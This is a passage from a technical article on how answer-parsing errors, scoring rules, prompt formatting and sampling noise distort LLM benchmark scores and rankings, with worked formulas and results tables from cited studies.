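This pattern also misreads "The answer is Argon". It returns A, the letter for helium, because it doesn't require the letter to stand alone. Some mistakes raise the model's score. The reply "A popular answer is C, but I think it's krypton" gets full credit because the pattern returns C, even though the model chose krypton, which is wrong.

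A better pattern could fix most of these errors. But when a reply is cut off before it gives an answer, the tester has to allow longer replies.

### How reading errors change a score

Let a be the true share of correct replies, f the chance that the program misses a correct reply, and g the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The measured score is then

s = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

The first term counts the correct replies that the program recognizes, and the second counts the wrong replies that it accepts.

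Suppose g is 0. A model with a = 0.80 and f = 0.10 scores 0.72, while a model with a = 0.76 and f = 0.01 scores 0.75. The first model gives more correct answers but scores lower because the program misses more of them.

Rankings can go wrong when the error rates f and g differ between models. If both rates were the same for every model, the score would be s = g + a(1 − f − g), and the models would stay in the right order as long as f + g was less than 1. The gaps between them would still shrink. With f = 0.10 and g = 0.02, for example, a true lead of 4 points would become 3.5.

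Missed answers lower the scores of strong models the most, since they have more correct answers to miss. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, missing 5% of its correct answers lowers its score by almost 5 points, which can easily exceed the gap between two leading models. Wrongly accepted answers matter more for weak models. If a model's true accuracy is 10%, accepting 5% of its wrong answers adds 4.5 points, nearly half of its true score.

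A tester who knows both rates can calculate the model's true accuracy from its score with a = (s − g)/(1 − f − g). For the model that scored 0.72, this gives 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. But the rates have to be right for that particular model and test, and someone has to read replies to estimate them.

### Replies that the program cannot parse

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured these errors for 36 open-weight, instruction-tuned models on 15 tests. They told the models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer, then used a program to search for those words. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the program found no answer, for some of the models on three multiple-choice tests.

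| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 135M | 97.6 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| EuroLLM, 1.7B | 94.1 | 69.9 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 21.8 | 47.4 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.6 | 16.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 1.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Larger models usually produced the required ending more often than smaller ones in the same family, but size did not predict this well across families. The smallest Qwen3 model almost always produced the ending, while OLMo 3 32B failed to produce it in half of its GPQA replies. Models tended to fail more often on harder tests, perhaps because their longer working reached the 2,048-token limit.

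These percentages aren't the same as f, since many of the unreadable replies would have been wrong even if they had been readable. To measure the effect on scores, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large model, Nemotron Super, judge every reply. Eleven people checked a sample and agreed with Nemotron in 97.5% of 3,212 judgments. Parsing failures lowered the 3B Llama model's score on multiple-choice tests by 8.5 points compared with its score under Nemotron's verdicts.

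A program can also find the answer but fail to match it with the reference, so a low rate of parsing failures doesn't guarantee a correct score. Qwen3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice tests, only 0.5 of them from parsing failures, and fell about 18 places among the 36 models. This is probably because the pattern keeps everything after "Final answer:", so an answer that includes the option's text as well as its letter doesn't exactly match "C". Gemma 3 27B lost 28.7 points on questions about a passage, almost all at the matching stage.

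The errors sometimes raised scores instead. For the smallest Llama model, the matching step added 1.7 points on multiple-choice tests because it accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected correct ones.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, reports several metrics for the same replies without naming a main one. Primus-Merged, a small model specialized in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. This was the largest difference, and the median among the eight models whose scores depended on the extraction rule was 1.3 points.

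Options mentioned in passing also caused errors in reading Primus-Merged's answers. On the SECURE benchmark, the model wrote explanations instead of bare letters, and the program took the first option letter in each explanation as the answer. The model scored 48 points below comparable models.

Newer and larger models had problems too, mostly because the test cut off their replies. RedSage-Bench stopped every reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while introducing its reasoning, so the program received no answer. Dropping the stopping rule, allowing enough tokens and removing the reasoning before extraction raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points.

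On another benchmark, SecEval, the limit was five tokens, but Microsoft's Azure service required at least 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The program searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough accidental matches to give the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

When Berriche and colleagues standardized the tests, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. They changed prompts and generation settings as well as answer extraction, so reading errors explain only part of these shifts.

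Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, scored the same replies in two ways. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A strict program first checked their replies for exact matches, closely similar wording or the same set of numbers. A small model from a different family, phi4-mini, then judged the same replies, except those to yes-or-no questions about contradictions, which kept their original scores.

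| Model | Strict score (%) | Strict rank | Judge's score (%) | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7 | 1 | 89.7 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7 | 3 | 88.6 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 10 | 94.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1 | 12 | 92.4 | 7 (tied) |

The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, which is not distinguishable from zero with only twelve models. One possible cause of the strict program's errors is its rule that the numbers in a reply must match those in the reference answer. A reply that shows its working contains numbers that a short reference answer doesn't. Pall found that longer replies didn't explain the disagreements after accounting for the type of question and the model.

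The judge's ranking may be wrong. Pall also read 174 replies on which phi4-mini and an earlier judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed, and agreed with phi4-mini only 43% of the time. The study therefore shows that the ranking depends heavily on the scoring rule, but it doesn't establish which model is best.

A third rule, which accepted an answer if either the strict program or the judge did, moved DeepSeek-R1-Distill from last place to a tie for first. This rule lowers f because a correct reply is marked wrong only if both methods miss it. But it raises g because a wrong reply is accepted if either method mistakes it for correct.

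### Number formats and apparent gaps between languages

Errors in reading the answer can also look like a difference in ability. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 250 school math problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French, which looked like a serious weakness.

The extraction program was written for English number formats. It deleted commas, took the last number after the word for "answer", and removed zeros after a decimal point. If a French reply gave two thousand as "2.000", the program treated the dot as a decimal point and returned 2. Bengali caused a different problem because models often wrote Bengali digits, while the reference answers used the digits 0 to 9.

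Peter and colleagues changed the extraction and also corrected mistakes in the translated questions. Their results make it possible to separate the two effects.

| Model and language | Original score (%) | New extraction only (%) | New extraction and corrected questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
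| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 |

For Gemma in Bengali, better extraction alone added 41 points. Correcting the questions without improving extraction would have lowered the score slightly, to 44.0%. The new program takes the last number in the reply, which works for these problems because the answers are whole numbers. Peter and colleagues warn that the program would need revision for other tests.

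### Reading errors that hide the benefit of reasoning

A program that extracts short answers well may do much worse when replies include explanations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU, using four kinds of prompt. They compared regular expressions with xFinder, a pair of models trained to extract answers. Four people labeled 1,000 replies.

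The table's agreement figures use the larger xFinder model and are Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. Like Scott's π, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

| Prompt | Replies with no pattern match (%) | Accuracy from patterns (%) | Accuracy from xFinder (%) | Patterns' agreement with people | xFinder's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 5.5 | 57.8 | 59.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 |
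| Request to reason first | 8.2 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Required answer format | 0.6 | 57.7 | 58.0 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Five solved examples | 0.8 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

When answers were extracted with regular expressions, asking for reasoning scored no better than requiring a short answer in a set format, so a tester using only that method could have concluded that reasoning didn't help. When xFinder was used instead, reasoning added 2.3 points. In science and mathematics subjects the difference was 3.6 points, and the regular expressions found no answer in 11.3% of the reasoned replies.

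Reading errors can also distort the apparent effect of training. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each problem in Math-500, a set of competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version with the usual grading program, but the difference was only 0.8 points with Math-Verify, a program designed to compare mathematical expressions.

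Math-Verify raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 78.0% to 84.4% but lowered the base model's from 88.8% to 85.2%. At least one of the programs therefore made mistakes that favored one version of the model. Wrongly accepted answers are especially likely to inflate scores when a model gets 20 attempts at each problem. If the program accepts 1% of wrong answers, and the errors are independent, a model that gets a problem wrong 20 times still has an 18% chance of receiving credit.

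### Whether a malformed reply should count as wrong

Some testers would call these results fair because the prompt asked for a certain format, and following instructions is a skill that many businesses need. Pall gives the example of a compliance system that parses a model's output automatically and can't use an answer it fails to parse, even if a person could read it.

The case against strict marking is that it combines two abilities, knowing the answer and following the format, in one number. A score of 72% could come from a model that knows 72% of the answers and always uses the right format, or from one that knows 80% and breaks the format one time in ten. A developer who can fix the format with a few lines of code would probably prefer the second model, but can't identify it from the score.

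*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) avoids this by reporting instruction following separately from accuracy on basic arithmetic. Phi-3-mini followed the instructions 96.6% of the time but got only 35.8% of the answers right. Qwen3 1.7B followed them 86.5% of the time and got 70.2% right.

Unclear instructions can also cause malformed replies. Pall's prompts told models to show their calculations but give no preamble, two instructions that are hard to follow together. In the cybersecurity audit, the CyberMetric benchmark showed the answer format with a placeholder, and Gemma 4 copied the placeholder into its reply. Berriche and colleagues reviewed all eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to measure whether models follow a format.

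For a test of knowledge, it makes more sense to accept any answer a reader can identify and to report format errors separately. Strict marking suits a test of automated software if the prompt states the software's rules.

Leaving unreadable replies out of the calculation is much harder to defend. On one cybersecurity task, the program could extract an answer from only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, so the benchmark's formula gave the model 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 replies gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of what the model knows, since the model scored 70.9% with standardized prompts and extraction. But a score of 0.2% would at least have alerted the tester to the problem.

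Some replies have no clear answer even for a careful reader. In one of Molfese and colleagues' examples, the reply contained an argument that most Venus figurines come from Europe (option A) but ended with "B. Africa". The human annotators labeled such replies as having no valid answer. Another tester might reasonably go by the final letter, so testers need to publish their rule for these cases too.

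### Several patterns, or a guess

The easiest remedy is to try several patterns in order. Srivastava and colleagues first look for an answer in a LaTeX box, the format they request. If there is none, their program searches for phrases such as "The answer is", then for code blocks and other formatting, and finally applies rules specific to each task. They developed the system from more than 5,000 replies and report a success rate of 98.7%.

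Each extra pattern reduces the number of missed answers but may increase the number of wrong ones. Suppose a program searches for "answer is ([A-J])" and, if that fails, takes the last capital letter standing alone. It now extracts C from "I choose C". It still returns B for the reply that mentions a common wrong answer, because the first pattern matches. If an unfinished reply ends with "Option A is too rare to", the program returns A, although the text was giving a reason to reject that option.

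When a program can't extract an answer from a reply, some tests choose an option at random, as Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) point out in *ABCD*. This adds points that have nothing to do with the reply. If extraction fails for 47.4% of replies, random choice adds about 4.7 points on a test with ten options and about 11.9 points on one with four.

Nowak and colleagues put a dash instead of a letter in front of every option, ask the model to write out its answer, and use a small model to find the option closest in meaning. This method tolerates different wording and added about 3% to the computing time. But it always selects an option, so it can still count a refusal or an unfinished reply as an answer.

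### Models trained to extract or check answers

The xFinder models matched human judgments more often than patterns did, but they often failed to flag replies that contained no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. The larger xFinder model labeled only 1.9% of them invalid. It labeled 10.9% invalid in another set of 1,000 replies, which argued for several options.

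An extraction model may also answer the question itself. To test this, Molfese and colleagues wrote ambiguous replies that didn't choose any option. For one type of reply to ARC-Challenge questions, the larger xFinder model still returned a letter 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. The tested model would have received credit for the extractor's knowledge. These replies were designed to cause errors, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower, but they show why g can rise when a capable model extracts the answers.

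A trained verifier checks whether a reply agrees with the reference answer without first extracting an answer from the reply. Larger general-purpose grader models can do this too, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 210 million parameters, on about a million replies labeled by Nemotron Super. It takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor. The table shows how often each method's verdict matched Nemotron Super's.

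| Test | Patterns and fixed rules (%) | Trained verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 88.7 | 96.4 |
| GPQA | 68.0 | 93.5 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 67.0 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 93.7 |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 91.6 | 92.5 |

A verifier can have high agreement and still miss many correct answers. The models got only about 15% of the AIME problems right, so a verifier that rejected every reply would be correct about 85% of the time. The trained verifier was wrong on 7.5% of replies. If all of those errors were rejections of correct replies, it missed about half of the correct replies. Testers therefore need to know f and g separately.

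Using the verifier only when a pattern finds nothing saves computation, but on multiple-choice tests this raised agreement from 88.8% to only 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the verifier read every reply. Most of the errors came from replies in which the pattern had found something.

The verifier's results also depend on its teacher, Nemotron Super, which supplied both the training labels and the test labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues correct for this with a formula of the same form as the error model, setting both error rates to 2.5%, the rate at which Nemotron Super and people disagree. The correction lowers the verifier's 97.7% to an estimated 95.3%. It assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to its teacher's, but a model trained on its teacher's labels may well have learned some of the same mistakes.

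### Checking replies by hand

People are the usual standard for judging these methods, and they are good at finding multiple-choice answers. The annotators in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* had an average agreement of 98.5 on the same scale as above. But when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 cases in which a person and Nemotron Super disagreed, they attributed 19% to the person misreading the reply and 17% to the model misreading it. Many of the other cases were ambiguous or very long.

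A small check can find serious faults but can't measure rare ones precisely. If a tester reads 200 correct replies and finds that the program missed four, the estimate of f is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 5%, which is too wide to rank models that are 2 points apart. The sample must also include replies that the program accepted, since reading only the rejected ones gives no information about g.

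The most useful replies to read are often those on which two methods disagree, because they reveal faults quickly. But these replies are selected for the disagreement, so their error rate doesn't apply to the whole test. Pall's review of 174 disputed replies has this limitation. Pall also read 64 replies on which the two judges agreed, and agreed with them on 89.1%, so some errors remained even where the judges agreed.

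### Forcing the answer into a schema

Testers can also prevent malformed replies instead of repairing them. A schema specifies the fields an output must contain and the values they may have, such as an "answer" field that must be A, B, C or D. At each step, constrained decoding gives zero probability to every token that could not lead to a valid output, so the model can produce only text that fits the schema. A program can then read the result reliably, unless the reply reaches its length limit or the provider blocks it.

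Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format such as JSON lowers accuracy. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned worse in required formats than in free text, although some did better at classification. One cause was the order of the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

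Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the prompts for structured output had been worse. Kurt repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and more closely matched prompts, and structured output did slightly better on all three. The company has an interest in this result, but *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), by Geng, Cooper and colleagues, also found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by a few points on the same kinds of task.

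*CRANE* (2025), by Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, helps explain why the results differ. It lets the model reason freely and constrains only the parts of the output that need a fixed form. On two tests of symbolic reasoning, this method scored up to 10 points higher than ordinary constrained or unconstrained decoding. This suggests that a schema does the most harm when it leaves the model no room to reason.

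Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found similar results when they asked for formats in the prompt, without constrained decoding. The table shows average accuracy across their models.

| Test | Only the final answer allowed (%) | Free reasoning, then a set ending (%) | No format required (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.1 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| MATH | 49.3 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| MMLU | 59.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
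| CoQA | 71.3 | 76.5 | 86.7 |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell 30 points when the prompt told the model not to show its working, but did not fall when the prompt only required a set ending. A required format at the end can still lower accuracy. On CoQA, where the prompt asked for an exact quotation from the passage, accuracy was 10 points lower than with no required format, perhaps because a natural answer often isn't an exact quotation.

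A tester who uses a schema should therefore let the model reason before it fills in the answer, and use the same arrangement for every model. Reasoning models that finish their working before the constrained reply may lose less accuracy, but the experiments by Tam, Kurt and their colleagues used older models that don't work this way. To check whether the schema affects the models in a particular test, the tester can run a sample of questions with and without it and read the replies whose answers change.

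## How prompt format and random sampling change the score

A model can score differently on the same questions even if a program reads every reply correctly. This can happen because the tester changed the prompt's wording or layout, or because the model gave different replies to an identical prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that these need separate checks. Running the same prompt again tests whether a result is repeatable, while changing the prompt tests whether the result depends on wording or layout.

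Whether the prompt or random sampling affects the score more depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) tested twelve models many times on each of ten prompts. For the originality of ideas, the prompt explained 36% of the variance and differences between repeated runs explained 11%. For fluency, which in creativity research means the number of ideas, differences between repeated runs explained 34% and the prompt explained at most 15%, even counting its different effects on different models.

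### Small changes in layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formatting changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning. They treated a format as a set of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Their program, FormatSpread, varies the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering but keeps the labels' wording. It scores the model under each format and reports the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

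They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, always with the same solved examples in the same order. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across the Llama 2 and Falcon models, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. In one task, which sorts passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Accuracy still varied with format when the models were larger, had more examples or were instruction-tuned.

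The format could also change which model scored higher. When one of Llama 2 13B and 70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 points under another. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so an ordinary significance test would have supported opposite conclusions depending on the format.

Good formats were hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a format, one after the other, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three formats' scores were in random order.

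FormatSpread also works on closed models. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 examples would take 320,000 requests per task, so it tests formats in small batches and uses most of its requests on those that look best or worst. With 40,000 requests per task, it measured a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of under $10 per task.

### Newer models

The scores of some recent models vary much less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and a third allowed only a letter as the response. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

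| Model | Simple question | Expert with set method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

The three large models scored close to 100%, so their scores couldn't move much and are weaker evidence. The two small models had plenty of room to move, but their scores changed by no more than 1.5 points. On a separate exam with only 77 questions, the small Llama model scored 53.2% with the simple question and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt. That difference was probably chance, because the larger test showed no such effect.

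Other tests still find large effects. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserve a question's meaning lowered scores by up to about 21%. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in performance, but this is an upper bound because single runs mix the effect of the prompt with sampling noise. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on models that generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time, changed only the markers around the code in a programming test. One model with half a billion parameters in its main network gained 6.2 points, while the scores of most of the larger models changed less.

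*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, gives the clearest example of a prompt format lowering a recent large model's score. With a standard prompt containing solved examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in one task. "Yes" was correct for only about half of them, so the model could hardly get more than half right. A simpler prompt without examples lowered the rate of "yes" answers to 45.5%, and the model answered 143 of 154 questions correctly. The same failure appeared in four other classification tasks but not in tasks that applied a legal rule with several parts.

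### Likelihood scoring is sensitive too

This problem can also affect testers who have access to the probabilities, even though likelihood scoring involves no sampling and no reading of replies. Sclar and colleagues got most of their results, including the 76-point spread, by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers.

Biderman and colleagues also used likelihood scoring to test GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy in both formats. The model scored 72.4% in cloze format and 26.5% with letters. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so chance can't explain the 46-point gap.

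After reading some of GPT-NeoX's output, Biderman and colleagues concluded that the model had failed to follow the letter format. They had an interest in the result because GPT-NeoX was trained on their own organization's collection of text. They write that if letters had been the usual format at the time, they might have judged the collection worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time looking for the wrong fault.

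That comparison changed both the prompt and the strings whose probabilities were compared. A second comparison, on MMLU, changed only the strings. The prompt listed the options both times, and the program compared the probabilities of either the letters or the full answers. Mistral 7B got 58.6% with letters and 48.3% with full answers, while Falcon 7B got 25.4% and 29.1%. The choice of strings alone therefore changed scores by as much as 10.3 points, and not always in the same direction.

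Likelihood scoring may still be less sensitive to small prompt changes than scoring written answers. When Sclar and colleagues changed one feature of the prompt format, accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 11% of cases under likelihood scoring and in 24% when a program checked whether the written output began with the right answer. Likelihood scores also varied less in Sorokovikova and colleagues' persona test on Llama 3.1 8B. In both studies, though, the written answers had to be very short, and some of their extra variation may come from how the program read them.

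### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks under twelve prompts, using greedy decoding. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared the replies with the reference answers.

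On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grader model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, and the rankings were also steadier. The correlations in the table measure how closely the models' rankings matched between two prompts, averaged over all pairs of prompts. For the last column, people marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark.

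| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, grader model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |

Using a grader model also reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8.

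On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, however, the rigid method was likelihood scoring. One of the twelve prompts told the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that obeys will start with "I", so the probability of an option at that position is a poor measure of its answer. For these benchmarks, the result supports reading the written reply, but it doesn't show that text-extraction patterns are the problem. On MATH, where a program simplified and compared the written expressions, fixed rules were as stable as the grader.

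*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* gives stronger evidence about errors in reading models' answers because it scored the same replies more than once. Asking five small models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions appeared to lower their average accuracy from 79.6% to 14.2%. The scoring program had read only the first character of each reply, which usually belonged to a word such as "The" or "Let". Using a text pattern to find the final answer in the same replies raised the average to 75.5%.

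In the same paper, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied by 56.8 points on ARC-Challenge across four other prompts. This appears to be the small model whose score moved by only 1.3 points in Ku's test, where a parser looked for the letter the model had chosen. The two tests used different questions and prompts, but first-character scoring probably explains much of the gap because it suits reasoning models very poorly.

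Scores remain somewhat sensitive to the prompt even with better scoring. For GPQA-Diamond, people judging the answers gave the same verdict under all twelve prompts on only 52% of the questions, and a rank correlation of 0.50 is too low to rank four similar models reliably. Changes from right to wrong on some questions largely cancel out changes from wrong to right on others, so a stable average can hide them. Hua and colleagues collected one reply per prompt, so we can't tell from their data whether the wording caused these changes or whether the model's answers to the same questions would have varied anyway.

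The legal example is less likely to be an artifact of scoring, because GPT-5.4's answers themselves seem to have changed from "yes" to "no". Rigid scoring probably explains many of the largest spreads, but the choice of prompt may still affect the score even with a better grader.

### Why the same prompt gives different replies

With sampling, two runs of the same prompt can diverge at any token where more than one continuation has a real chance of being chosen. Each run then continues from its own text, so the same model may reach different answers to the same question if it starts a calculation by multiplying in one run and dividing in the next. A long chain of reasoning contains many points where runs can diverge.

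Greedy decoding, or a temperature of zero, removes the random draw but doesn't guarantee identical replies. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Calculating a logit takes thousands of additions, usually at lower precision, and a server may order them differently depending on how many other requests it is processing. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the replies diverge from there.

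Lowering the temperature was never a good way to make scores more precise, and some newer closed models no longer let testers set it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why lowering it doesn't help, using an imaginary true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from differences between runs. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it.

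*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in real results. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, most of the noise came from differences between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, but the total noise was similar. Fixing the random seed doesn't help much either, since it reproduces replies only for exactly the same model.

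### How large the error is

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times, the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Here x is the model's expected score on a question, which for right-or-wrong marking is its chance of answering correctly. Var(x) measures how much x varies between questions. σ² is the variance between runs on one question, and E[σ²] is its average over the questions. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

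If a model answers each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions once and gets 80% right, Var(x) and E[σ²] add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is √(0.16/198), or 2.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of 4.0 points if the scores are treated as independent. Two equally good models would then differ by 2 points or more over half the time, so a 2-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

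How much repeated runs help depends on how the 0.16 divides between questions and runs. The table gives the standard error in points for three possible divisions.

| Runs per question | All from questions | Half from each | All from runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the first case, the model always answers the same 80% of the questions correctly and always misses the rest, so running it again adds no information. In the last case, it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. When half the variance comes from each source, unlimited runs would reduce the error only to 2.0 points. Doubling the number of questions, n, would reduce it to the same level with one run per question, because both parts of the variance are divided by n.

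A tester who makes ten runs must average the results for each question before calculating the standard error. Treating the 1,980 replies as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points in every case, which is far too low if the model keeps missing the same questions. The error is also underestimated when related questions are treated as independent. On MGSM, a set of math problems translated into several languages, Miller found that accounting for the shared problems raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

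The variation between questions does not matter if the tester cares only about those exact questions, such as a list of unsolved problems. But most people who read a GPQA score want to know how the model would handle other difficult science questions.

### Comparing models on the same questions

The cheapest way to reduce the error is to compare two models question by question. Both usually find many of the same questions hard, and subtracting their scores on each question removes this shared difficulty:

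Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

For instance, suppose model A answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 162. They differ on 20 questions, of which B gets 12 right and A gets 8. The standard error of the difference is now about 2.3 points instead of 4.0. B's lead is still weak evidence that B is better, since 20 tosses of a fair coin would split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time.

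Averaging over repeated runs also helps. Wang calculated how large the accuracy gap between two models must be to reach the usual 5% significance level on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, when accuracy is about 50%.

| Method | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 |
| Separate scores, averaged over runs | 8 |
| Same questions compared, one run | 8 |
| Same questions compared, averaged over runs | 2–4 |

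Comparing scores on the same questions removes much of the variation between questions, and averaging repeated runs reduces the variation between runs, so the two methods work best together. Wang found that differences between runs are usually the larger source of noise in such comparisons at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, which makes repeated runs worthwhile.

Miller works through a similar case with 198 questions and calculates how large the true gap between two models must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The gap must be 13.2 points with one run and 7.5 with ten. These figures contain a small arithmetic error, and the stated correlation of 0.5 between the models gives 12.9 and 6.8 points instead. With either set of figures, ten runs on this many questions would usually miss a real lead of 2 points.

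Biderman and colleagues reproduce GPQA results for OpenAI and Anthropic models in two charts, one showing a single run and the other showing confidence intervals from ten runs. They write that the charts lead to very different conclusions about which models are better.

### What the remedies cost

Comparing two models question by question requires no extra replies, but it does require each model's result on every question. Readers can't make this comparison if they have only the averages from two companies' reports. Publishing the score for each question would solve this with almost no extra work.

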